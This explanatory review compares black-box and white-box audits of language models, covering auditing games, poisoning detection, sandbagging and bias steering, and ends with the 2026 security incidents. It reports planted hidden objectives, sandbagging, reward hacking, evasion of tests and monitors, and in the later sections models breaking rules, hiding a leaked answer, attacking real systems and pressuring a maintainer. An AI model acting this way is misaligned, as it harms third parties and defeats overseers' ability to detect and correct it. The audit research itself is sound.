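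Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one of the first such trials in 2025. They trained a model to pursue and conceal an objective that involved exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. Three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

This result shows that people can find a concealed objective, but it does not show whether they need access to the model's internals. Training data can reveal a planted behaviour, so a team with both the data and the weights could succeed using either. Four teams are too few to tell how much each contributed. The game also included no models without a concealed objective, so it did not penalise unfounded suspicion. People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, and most later studies have used language models as investigators.

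### Three kinds of secret

Cywiński and colleagues trained models to keep three kinds of secret. The first plays a guessing game and gives hints about a word, such as "gold", that it never writes. The second receives a question and an instruction written in Base64, a simple code, and follows the instruction without revealing what it says. The third answers questions as if it knew the user's gender but denies knowing it. The second was made from a model with 70 billion parameters and the other two from a model with 9 billion.

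The auditor was a small language model that was told what kind of secret to look for. In the harder test, it received a prompt that tried to make the tested model reveal its secret, the tested model's reply, which was usually a refusal, and the output of one tool. The table shows how often the auditor guessed the word or gender correctly. For the coded instruction, the auditor made five guesses, and the table shows the average score out of 100 that GPT-4 gave to the closest guess.

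| What the auditor received besides the reply | Secret word | Coded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens tokens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Tokens most similar to the activations | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Sparse autoencoder features, described in words | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Sparse autoencoder features, as tokens | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| A prefilled answer | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
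| A message written as the user | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

The two black-box techniques in the last rows did far better than the others on two of the secrets, but no technique worked well for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues think the training strongly suppressed that particular English word, because the black-box techniques worked better when used to ask for it in another language.

The white-box tools were at a disadvantage in this test because they read the model's internal states while it was refusing, whereas prefilling and user-turn sampling each produced new text in which it might write the secret. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse without retrieving its secret, which leaves the white-box tools nothing to find. An investigator with white-box access could have prefilled the answer and read the activations during that run, but the researchers did not test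 this combination.

White-box tools helped much more in a second test, where ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint, led the model to use its secret. The auditor named the secret word 42.1 per cent of the time from the hint alone and 84.0 per cent of the time with the logit lens. Logit-lens readings from the original model, before it learned the secret, lowered the score to 19.4 per cent, so the useful signal came from the planted knowledge. Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features raised the auditor's accuracy in guessing the user's gender from 51.8 to 85.4 per cent. Cywiński and colleagues did not try the black-box techniques on these prompts, so the test shows only that internal readings help an auditor who otherwise has just one reply. They acknowledge that a person or a capable model might uncover the secrets by talking to the model for longer.

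The results also depended on the training data. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models only on examples related to the secret. This biased the activations towards the secret and made white-box tools look unrealistically good at finding the word. When they added ten times as much unrelated conversation, the white-box tools' advantage on direct questions largely disappeared.

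### An agent with a choice of tools

An auditor of a real model wouldn't know what kind of secret to look for, so Sheshadri and colleagues tested a more open-ended investigation in AuditBench. They planted 14 behaviours in a 70-billion-parameter model, including flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers.

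The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training models on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by showing them good denials alone or by also penalising confessions. This gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

The investigator, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. In most tests it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the behaviour, and a classifier counted the run as a success if any guess was right. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

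With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. Some behaviours, such as flattery, were obvious in ordinary conversation even though the models rarely confessed to them. Giving the agent prefilling, user-turn sampling or plain text completion made almost no difference, with success rates between 34.5 and 35.0 per cent. (In plain text completion, the model continues a text without any chat formatting.)

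The same three techniques became the best tools in the study when Sheshadri and colleagues added scaffolding, in which a second language model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and gave the agent the results. The success rate rose to 51.6 per cent with prefilling, 53.2 per cent with user-turn sampling and 58.0 per cent with text completion.

The effect of white-box tools depended on how the target had been trained. They helped most with models trained on documents and then shown good denials, where the five tools averaged 46.9 per cent, compared with 40.2 per cent for chat alone. They made little difference on models trained on conversations and shown good denials. On models penalised for confessing, they averaged 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone.

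Even the gain of 6.7 points looks small beside the best black-box result, from scaffolded text completion, which succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time on the same document-trained models. That tool suits these targets unusually well, because a model trained on documents about its own behaviour may start to reproduce them when asked to continue a text. On the hardest targets, which were trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, no black-box or white-box tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

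White-box tools made a large difference in some cases. One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one document-trained model, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. It found it in 8 runs with a sparse autoencoder, because features about governance and regulation prompted it to ask about AI policy, and in 14 with an activation oracle. However, it found it in 15 runs with scaffolded prefilling and 15 with scaffolded text completion, neither of which requires internal access.

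### The gap between evidence and discovery

Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools by checking whether the tools' output contained useful evidence about the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this check often failed to help the agent using them. The researchers call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and identify three causes.

The agent never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. When it could prefill the model's response, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps because the agent no longer has to think of good prompts or remember to try them.

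A tool can also distract the agent. One tool added a vector to the models' activations to steer them towards honesty. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults. Its overall success rate fell to 22.3 per cent, well below the rate for chat alone.

Black-box evidence caused similar problems. Petri is an automated tool that holds many test conversations with a model and summarises the most worrying ones. Agents that read its summaries asked the model about a third as many questions of their own as agents that didn't. They detected deference to users who are wrong in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries. But they found a planted concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without the summaries.

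Finally, the agent sometimes had the right evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis. One model, when given programming problems it could not solve, wrote code that passed only the listed tests and presented it as a full solution. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent then asked the model general questions about puzzles and coding, but never gave it an impossible problem. Someone who already knew about this behaviour would recognise the features as a clue, but they also fit many other explanations.

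The gap makes it harder to tell how useful white-box access is. A weak result may mean that the internal reading contained nothing useful, or that this agent could not interpret it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same features, but it might also write better prompts without scaffolding, so the comparison could shift in either direction.

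### True, false and missing explanations

A white-box tool can also seem useful because the black-box investigator never asked the right question. Zhong and colleagues call this the "elicitation confounder". If prompting alone could have revealed the behaviour, finding it with a white-box tool doesn't show that access to internals was necessary.

The Pando benchmark varies what a model reveals when asked. It uses 720 models with 2 billion weights each, trained to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using hidden rules about one to four of ten listed facts. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully. Another third learned to give false explanations that named facts the rule did not use. The rest learned only to answer yes or no.

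For each model, the investigator, GPT-5.1, was given ten decisions and the output of at most one tool, and proposed a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 new cases. The prefilling tool started the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and let the model finish the sentence. The table shows the percentage of new decisions that GPT-4.1 predicted correctly.

| Tool | No explanation | True explanations | False explanations |
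|---|---|---|---|
| None (ten decisions only) | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Prefilling | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Plain gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

When the models explained themselves truthfully, prefilling did best, but it beat relevance patching by only 2.4 points, and each figure has a margin of error of about 2 points. Relevance patching is a gradient-based method that scores how much each fact contributed to the answer. When the explanations were false, prefilling did slightly worse than having no tool, while relevance patching gained 3.7 points over the ten decisions alone. When the models gave no explanation, relevance patching gained 4.7 points.

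These gains in accuracy understate how much relevance patching revealed. To predict a decision, the investigator needs to know which facts matter and the exact thresholds, such as a price below $50,000. Zhong and colleagues separately scored how well the investigator identified the relevant facts, using F1, a measure that penalises both missing facts and wrongly included ones. For models that gave no explanation, relevance patching raised this score from 61.6 to 78.4 per cent. When the investigator had only three decisions to work from instead of ten, relevance patching's lead in accuracy over no tool grew to about 10 points.

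A black-box investigator can make up much of the difference with a good assumption. The program that assumed small decision trees averaged 77.1 per cent on models without explanations and 78.5 per cent on those with false ones, where relevance patching was only 0.2 points better. Knowing the right kind of rule therefore helped nearly as much as seeing inside the model, though an auditor of an ordinary model wouldn't have that knowledge.

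### Why most internal readings added nothing

The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing all had full access to the models' internals, but none reliably improved on the ten decisions alone. To find out why, Zhong and colleagues looked at the scores that several tools gave to five of the facts about cars, such as brand and colour. They measured how much of the variation in scores depended on which fact was being scored, and how much more they could explain by knowing whether the hidden rule used that fact.

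| Tool | Variation explained by which fact it is | Further variation explained by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Plain gradients | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| Sparse autoencoder, by feature strength | 10.2% | 2.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder, by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The logit lens mostly scored some facts higher than others, regardless of whether the rule used them. The facts were in the activations because the model had to read the whole description, but their presence did not show how the model decided. Gradients measure how sensitive the answer is to each fact, so they reflect how the model uses the information, which is needed for prediction.

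The last row is more puzzling, because that method also uses gradients, to choose which features to report. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the dictionary's features do not divide up the gradient well. The dictionary was trained on the original model, before any rule was planted, so it may have had no suitable feature for the new decision.

Zhong and colleagues also gave an AI research agent about 25 hours to improve the investigator. The agent tried 78 variants, at a cost of about $600, and discarded most of those that used other internal signals. The best version was 1 to 2 points more accurate than relevance patching. This suggests that better prompts and formatting would not have made the other signals useful, at least on this task.

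### Comparing a poisoned model with its original

An auditor who has an earlier version of the model can look for changes. In *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026), an attacker plants a behaviour by slipping a few examples into a model's training data. The examples all come from one task, such as writing short verses, and contain the same unwanted content, such as the word "Guatemala". The trained model then mentions Guatemala in its verses but behaves normally on other tasks. The auditor doesn't know which task the attacker chose or what content to look for.

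To find the task, Sun and colleagues give the suspect model and its original version the same texts from 141 candidate tasks and measure how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ. They then sample answers for the three tasks with the largest differences and search for words or phrases that often appear in the suspect's answers but never in the original's. They call this method black-box, but by the usual definitions it is grey-box because it requires token probabilities, though only for the five most likely tokens at each position.

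The main test set has 108 poisoned models, each with 8 billion weights. Comparing token probabilities ranked the right task in the top three for 73 models. Comparing final hidden states did so for 25, and comparing the outputs of the last attention layer did so for 29. The token-probability method used more prompts than the other two, but its count fell only to 66 when all three used the same prompts.

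The internal states contained at least as much information as the token probabilities, which are computed from the final hidden state, so the difference in results must come from how Sun and colleagues compared the states. For each task, they averaged the states over many positions and measured the angle between the two models' averages. Averaging can hide changes that occur at only a few positions, and the angle counts all directions equally, although some affect the output much more than others. Token probabilities instead reflect the part of the final hidden state that the output layer uses.

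Methods that used internal states did much better when Sun and colleagues also had clean models, fine-tuned on the same kind of data without the poison. They measured whether each suspect model had changed more than clean models usually do, and this put the right task in the top three for all 108 suspect models. But needing clean models is a demanding requirement, and the method may mainly detect which tasks a model has trained on. In three pairs of models trained on the same task, one poisoned and one clean, the attention-based version ranked that task first for both models.

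Better task-finding would also have added little to the audit. The complete method identified the right task in 56 of the 108 models. Even when given the task in advance, the search for repeated content caught only 64, so a perfect white-box locator could have added at most eight. Most of the missed attacks were weak and seldom produced the unwanted content. Sun and colleagues also tested whether answers with the planted content looked unusual inside the model. Over 9,720 answers, this signal had an AUROC of 0.519, barely better than chance.

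### Innocent models and false alarms

The method flagged only one of 30 clean models. Many trials include no clean models, so they can't show how often a tool would flag one by mistake. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included models that were not sandbagging but were designed to look as if they were. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test, for example so that developers underestimate how dangerous a model is.

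A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to identify which ones were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Two models underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Cedar imitated a much smaller model on most tests. Oak underperformed only in computer security challenges, and its "password" was whether the descriptions of its software tools were indented by two spaces or four. The other three models did not sandbag, but two of them had quirks, such as using too many double negatives.

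In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, but could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It gave all three innocent models a probability of sandbagging above 90 per cent, and declared only Cedar, which was sandbagging, fit for release. Taylor and colleagues think the team may have exaggerated its confidence because the rules required high probabilities to win, but it plainly leaned towards the wrong answer on most of the models.

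Black-box methods failed on Cedar because the red team had trained it to match the smaller model's token probabilities, which made its mistakes look genuine. Prompts designed to bring out hidden ability improved some benign models more than they improved Cedar. One benign model was a copy of the small model that the blue team used for comparison, padded with layers that did nothing. The blue team rated this padded copy the most suspicious of all because they expected a larger model to do better.

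A probe for deception did detect something unusual in Cedar, with high scores across many tests. The blue team had trained the probe on true and false statements that the model read after being told to play an honest or dishonest character. After the game, Taylor and colleagues found that the scores were lower when Cedar received its password. But the double negatives also set off probes, as the red team had hoped, and the blue team could not tell which signals to trust. On Oak, the probe did not help because its scores did not rise when the model was sandbagging.

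In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that test, and the team raised its estimate for Cedar from 25 to 96 per cent. It also cleared one innocent model. But it dropped its correct suspicion of Oak, and so judged two of the five models correctly. The team did not have time to train the models on the security challenges. When the researchers did so later, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

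Training the models was therefore the most useful form of access in this game, and it doesn't require reading activations. It also produced false alarms, since it raised the science test score of one model that wasn't sandbagging by 10 points. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. A developer who wants to know a model's true ability can train every model this way, without deciding which ones were sandbagging.

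The blue team did not use sparse autoencoders, which might have helped. When Taylor and colleagues tried them after the game, they found features for errors and hedging in both sandbagging models. But the strongest feature in the original model, which was not sandbagging, concerned refusing unethical requests. An investigator who didn't know which models were sandbagging could easily have mistaken that feature for evidence of it.

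### Comparing the trials

The studies differ in so many ways that their success rates can't be combined into one estimate of what white-box access is worth.

| Study | Size of the target models (weights) | How the researchers planted the behaviour | Investigator | Innocent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cywiński and colleagues | 9 and 70 billion | Examples of using and hiding a secret | Small language model | No |
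| Sheshadri and colleagues | 70 billion | Conversations or documents, then training against confession | AI agent | No |
| Zhong and colleagues | 2 billion | 100,000 decisions, with or without reasons | Two language models in sequence | No |
| Sun and colleagues | 8 billion in the main set | 10 to 50 poisoned examples among 1,000 normal ones | Fixed statistical procedure | Yes |
| Taylor and colleagues | 70 billion for both sandbaggers | Imitation of a weaker model | Team of people | Yes |

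Model size doesn't obviously explain the results. Black-box methods won clearly with 70-billion-weight models in AuditBench but failed badly with models of the same size in the sandbagging game. The kind of behaviour the red team had trained the models to hide mattered more. In AuditBench the behaviour had to appear in some conversations, so an agent that tried enough prompts could find it by chance. Cedar's behaviour consisted of ordinary-looking mistakes, and no single mistake could reveal it.

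The tests also gave each kind of tool different advantages. Cywiński and colleagues let black-box techniques generate new text, while the white-box techniques took internal readings from a refusal. AuditBench gave its black-box tools a second language model to write prompts. The white-box tools benefited because nobody had trained the models to evade them. AuditBench's models were trained to resist prompts and prefilled answers, and a third of Pando's were trained to mislead anyone who asked for reasons. Taylor and colleagues forbade their red team to train against white-box detectors. The black-box tools often performed better anyway, which strengthens the case for trying them first.

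Most of the trials also compared the two kinds of access as alternatives. An auditor who can read activations can almost always send prompts too, and would want to know what the readings add after thorough prompting. Pando comes closest to measuring this, and found a gain of about 3 to 5 points from gradient-based methods when the model's own explanations are missing or false.

### How planted behaviours differ from natural ones

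A planted behaviour usually comes from brief training on a narrow topic. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small and easily interpreted part of a model's representations. A behaviour that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be spread more widely and be harder to interpret. White-box tools could therefore do worse on natural behaviours than on planted ones.

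Zhong and colleagues argue that their negative results are informative for a similar reason. If a tool fails on a simple rule in a small model, it is unlikely to succeed on a harder problem. But this assumes that planting a rule makes it easier to find.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, give reasons to doubt that assumption. They tested 80 of the Pando models and found that planting the rule had also damaged them in other ways. Their scores for general conversation had fallen to about 86 per cent of the original model's, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original's. They then planted the same rules using a gentler kind of training, which rewards a model for preferring one answer over another, and this repaired much of the damage. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models that had regained the most general ability. It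 may therefore have failed in Pando partly because of how the models were trained, although a correlation can't establish this.

The retraining also affected black-box evidence. When asked to explain its decision, one released car-buying model gave no reason because it had learned to answer with a single word. The retrained version gave a reason, which made it easier to audit. Some apparent secrecy may therefore be an unintended effect of training.

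Wang and colleagues also planted biases in medical models with 8 billion weights, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor investigated 163 of these models. All three white-box tools helped the auditor find racial bias, but steering the models towards honesty made it worse at finding age bias. Black-box auditing worked best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias. Among models with the racial bias, an internal reading revealed more in those that had kept more of their medical knowledge. Among models with a gender bias, it revealed less in those that had kept more conversational ability, so better training methods will not shift all the results in one direction.

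A planted behaviour may also lack the reasoning that would accompany a natural one. The sandbagging models had learned to give worse answers in certain conditions, and may have had no internal representation of themselves as deceiving anyone. A model that decided to underperform for some purpose would have to work out when to do so, and that reasoning might appear in its chain of thought or set off a probe, making the model easier to catch. But it might also notice and resist attempts to restore its performance, which a model following a simple password rule can't do.

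Most investigators in these trials also knew that there was something to find. An auditor of an ordinary model does not know this and has to decide when to stop looking. If she finds nothing, she cannot infer how likely the model is to be safe from success rates on planted behaviours alone, because that also depends on how common hidden behaviours are in models nobody has tampered with and how closely they resemble the planted ones.

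## Audits of systems in use and the dispute over access

Auditors of real systems usually have to negotiate for access. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and listed five weaknesses of audits that rely on it. Cathy O'Neil, who runs a company that audits algorithms, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), on her blog mathbabe. She called all five points wrong, but she accepted three as true and objected only that they don't matter.

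| Criticism of black-box audits | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| Auditors can't try every input, so they guess which ones matter and miss unusual failures | Auditors can use all the historical data, which shows how the system treated actual people |
| Auditors can't study a system's components separately | True, but an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, not where |
| A system can pass tests for discrimination and still have biased reasoning | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
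| Black-box explanations of decisions are often unreliable | True, but explanations of algorithms are almost always nonsense, so auditors should test for harm instead |
| Auditors learn little about how to fix a fault | True, but repairs are an engineer's job, and an auditor who also made them would have a conflict of interest |

O'Neil wants to use an audit to decide whether a system is harming people. Casper and colleagues also want to know why, and to predict failures that nobody has seen yet. How much access an auditor needs depends partly on the system.

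### Lending systems and general-purpose models

O'Neil has the stronger case when a system decides on loans or job applications. A lender keeps a record of every application and decision, so an auditor can compare how often it approved black and white applicants with similar finances. The records contain the inputs the system actually received, so the auditor doesn't have to guess which ones matter. The lender would also find it harder to cheat than on a fixed set of test questions, because it could improve its results only by treating real customers differently.

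Historical records leave out people who never applied, and they can't show how the system will treat new kinds of applicant, so the auditor has to repeat the comparison regularly. Casper and colleagues point out that in the European Union, people harmed by an automated decision may also have a right to an explanation. O'Neil's advice to stop explaining algorithms doesn't help these people, but a counterfactual explanation often would, and an auditor can look for one with queries alone.

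A general-purpose language model has no such records before its release, and afterward people use it in so many ways that past cases are a poor guide to rare ones. In 2026, after several of its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during security tests, Anthropic did something close to O'Neil's kind of audit. It searched about 481 million transcripts and found no incidents as serious as the four it already knew about. But the search could find only harm that had already happened, and Anthropic's tests before release had not shown that its models might behave this badly.

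Being able to test components separately also matters more for these models. A chatbot may refuse a dangerous request because the model declines or because a separate filter blocks it. The difference matters if someone steals the weights or finds a way around the filter. An auditor can tell the two apart by testing the model with the filter switched off, which requires the developer's cooperation but not access to activations.

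Consistently good test results are weaker evidence about a language model than about a lending system, because a language model may detect an artificial test and behave better than usual, while a lender's records come from real decisions.

Casper and colleagues recommend gradient-based searches and fine-tuning for finding failures that nobody has seen. Fine-tuning was also the most useful form of access in the sandbagging game. They also describe latent-space attacks, in which the auditor directly alters the model's activations. If no modest change to the activations produces harmful behaviour, it is less likely that any input will. The evidence for this comes mainly from image classifiers, and a search that finds nothing can't prove that a model is safe.

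### Testing for bias by changing internal states

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) presents a bias audit that changes a model's activations. In the usual black-box test, auditors write "male" or "female" into a loan application and compare the model's answers. The white-box audit leaves gender out of the text and changes the model's internal representation of it.

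The researchers first find a direction in activation space that represents gender. They give the model sentences that reflect gender stereotypes and measure how strongly its output probabilities associate each sentence with women or men. They then combine the activations for these sentences, weighted by those associations, into a steering vector $v$. Because the weights come from the model's output instead of human labels, the vector is more likely to match how the model itself encodes gender.

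For each application, the method removes whatever the activation $h$ already contains along this direction, then adds a chosen amount of $v$:

$$h'=h-\rho\,\hat v+\lambda v,\qquad \rho=(h-\bar h_o)\cdot\hat v.$$

Here $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1, and $\bar h_o$ is the average activation for gender-neutral texts. Suppose that average is (1, 2), an applicant's activation is (3, 5) and $v$ is (4, 0). Then $\rho$ is 2, and removing it gives (1, 5). Setting $\lambda$ to 1 then gives (5, 5), and setting it to −1 gives (−3, 5). The second number, which is unrelated to gender in this example, stays the same.

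Cyberey and colleagues run the rest of the model with 11 values of $\lambda$, from −1 at the masculine end to 1 at the feminine end, and fit a straight line to the outputs. The slope is the bias score. If the predicted chance of bad credit falls steadily from 40 per cent at the masculine end to 30 per cent at the feminine end, the score is −5 percentage points per unit of $\lambda$.

The researchers applied the method to four simulated tasks: criminal verdicts and sentences, credit scoring, university admissions and medical exam questions. They used three general models with 7 or 8 billion weights (Llama 3.1, Ministral and Qwen2.5) and three specialised ones, for law (Saul-7B), finance (Fin-Llama3) and medicine (Med-Llama3). On admissions and medicine, both black-box and white-box tests showed little bias in most models.

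The best evidence for the new method came from credit scoring, using the profiles of 1,000 loan applicants. When the profile stated the applicant's gender, Llama 3.1 predicted bad credit for women only 0.7 percentage points less often than for men, but steering gave a score of −5.1. To check whether the larger figure reflected a real risk, the researchers replaced the stated gender with first names. With only the most strongly gendered names, the difference between women and men was 4.3 points, so an ordinary detail like a name could produce a bias that the first black-box test had not detected. The difference fell to 1.3 points when they included names slightly less typical of one sex.

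The results for criminal verdicts are harder to interpret. Each model read a sentence spoken by a defendant, in either African American or mainstream white English, and had to convict or acquit. In the table, a positive number means more convictions for black defendants. The first two results columns give differences in percentage points, and the last two give slopes from steering with vectors made from different sets of texts.

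| Model | Black-box test, dialect changed | Black-box test, race stated | Steering, vector from dialects | Steering, vector from texts about racial identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul-7B | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

The contrast between a small effect of dialect and a large effect of steering is greatest in Saul-7B, the legal model. But the second steering vector scored less than a quarter as high as the first. Cyberey and colleagues think this is probably because the two vectors came from different layers and had different scales.

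The black-box tests did find large effects when the prompt stated the speaker's race, but in the opposite direction from steering. Perhaps the models have learned to be careful when a prompt mentions race explicitly. Cyberey and colleagues take the conflict between the two black-box tests as evidence that such tests are unreliable, but both may be correct for the inputs they used. A court that told the model each defendant's race could expect an effect like the one in the second column of results, regardless of the steering scores.

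A steered state is evidence about ordinary use only if ordinary inputs produce similar states. Steering shows that later layers would respond to a change in the representation of gender, but the effect in practice also depends on how much real applications change that representation. With a slope of −5, two groups of applicants whose activations differed by 0.2 on the $\lambda$ scale would differ by one percentage point in predicted risk. That may be why stating the applicant's gender had so little effect on Llama 3.1.

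Fitting a straight line can also hide an effect that changes direction. Anthropic describes such a case in its April 2026 system card (a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety) for Claude Mythos Preview. In one session, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given. Strengthening a feature for unsafe code made the model more likely to refuse the task, while weakening the feature made the model use ordinary methods instead. Both changes reduced the searching, so the fitted slope could be near zero even though the feature had a large effect.

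Steering is most useful to an auditor as a source of leads. If it suggests that a model depends on gender, she can look for realistic inputs, such as names, that produce the same bias. She would need such inputs anyway to show a lender or a court that the system treats real people unfairly.

### What developers found in their own models

Developers have full access to their own models, so their assessments are a guide to what outside auditors might gain from the same access. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to use tools from mechanistic interpretability.

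While training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features to choose which transcripts to examine. It selected features for concepts such as deception and cheating, and flagged transcripts in which any of these features was unusually active. A language model sorted the flagged transcripts, and researchers read the most worrying ones. The features only needed to identify transcripts worth reading, because the transcripts showed what the model had done.

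Internal readings sometimes suggested a motive that did not appear in the transcript. In one training episode, the model was instructed not to use macros, Python or scripts. It used macros anyway, and its code began by setting a variable, "No_macro_used", to "True". The variable had no effect. An activation verbaliser's output described it as a "compliance marker" meant for "potential checkers", though the model had written nothing about anyone checking its work. A careful reader might have guessed the variable's purpose from its name. Anthropic did not test whether the internal reasoning about a checker influenced the code.

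Another episode shows how internal evidence can help in judging intent. An early version of the model had instructions not to read certain database records. While working on something else, it wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer to its task. It submitted that answer with a wider margin of error to avoid looking suspicious.

The cover-up was visible in the model's written reasoning. The internal readings showed no worrying features active when the model wrote the search. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the search was an accident, but the evidence is weak because a sparse autoencoder may lack the relevant feature. In a third episode, the verbaliser repeatedly described thoughts about grading, but no sparse autoencoder feature corresponded to them. Anthropic suspected that the autoencoder's dictionary of features was too small.

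Anthropic used the verbaliser to look for signs that Mythos Preview internally represented its situation as a test, excluding scenarios openly identified as tests. It found signs in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns, and another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. Only seven of about 2,700 turns from real programming sessions showed such signs. In most of the test turns with signs, the model had not mentioned a test. In one scenario, the model refused to help buy enriched uranium, and its written reasoning discussed nuclear proliferation, but the verbaliser described the conversation as a safety evaluation.

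The verbaliser could have recovered text from the activations and recognised for itself that the scenarios were artificial. Anthropic therefore also weakened directions in an earlier version of the model that were associated with being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The model then cooperated more often with harmful requests, while weakening random directions had smaller effects or no significant ones. The increase was moderate, and deception rose only slightly. The intervention might also have made the model less cautious in general. Still, the experiment gives some reason to think that ordinary behavioural tests make the model look slightly safer than it is, which could not be learned from a transcript in which the model never mentions being tested.

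### Evidence from the 2026 security incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of the four incidents it had found in its transcripts. In the most serious, Claude Mythos 5 had the task of retrieving a secret from a simulated company. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used login credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

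Throughout the attack, the model wrote that the internet it was using was a simulation. In July, Anthropic accepted this as the reason for the model's behaviour. By September, Anthropic thought the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

Most of the evidence for this change came from text. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the result of each action without the rest of the transcript, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in the results of only 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, adding clues that the internet was real. With these clues, the model said its target might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it still took harmful actions in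 about 45 per cent. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

Anthropic then looked for signs that the model had doubts it did not write down. The model took 234 actions while describing its surroundings as simulated. For 44 of these actions, a natural language autoencoder produced a description of the surroundings as real. A second tool compared activations with those that usually come before a given word. It found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences that called the surroundings simulated, against 8.2 per cent in a control.

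Anthropic calls these results weakly suggestive and inconclusive by themselves, which seems right. The model had been reading web pages from real companies, so its activations must have contained much information about them. The autoencoder could have inferred from that information that the pages were real, as separate copies of the model did. The 44 descriptions would be stronger evidence if the autoencoder rarely produced similar ones when a model's environment was simulated. Anthropic's experiments also changed the transcript rather than the activations, so they don't show whether any hidden doubt affected what the model did.

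Anthropic could explain much of another incident by changing only the text given to the model. Claude Opus 4.7 had correctly recognised its target as a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. When Anthropic reran the incident with an added notice from the company's system that access was forbidden, the share of runs in which the model interacted with the target fell from about 69 to 23 per cent. A direct instruction to stay away reduced it to zero.

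A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it. Anthropic found that one of its newer monitors would have missed the PyPI attack because it accepted the model's argument that the internet was simulated. This is a good reason to want a signal that doesn't depend on the model's own account. But the internal readings in this case were too weak to show whether monitoring activations would have worked better.

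### What outside evaluators can examine

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar incident in July 2026. AISI reports that it ran a security challenge 122 times with several models, and that in 10 runs a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these runs involved Mythos 5, which AISI was testing without its usual security safeguards. According to AISI (2026), in the worst case Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

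Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the incident for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They built simulated versions of the challenge, read the model's reasoning and asked it questions. They found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Their findings, based only on the model's behaviour and written reasoning, are close to what Anthropic concluded about the PyPI attack.

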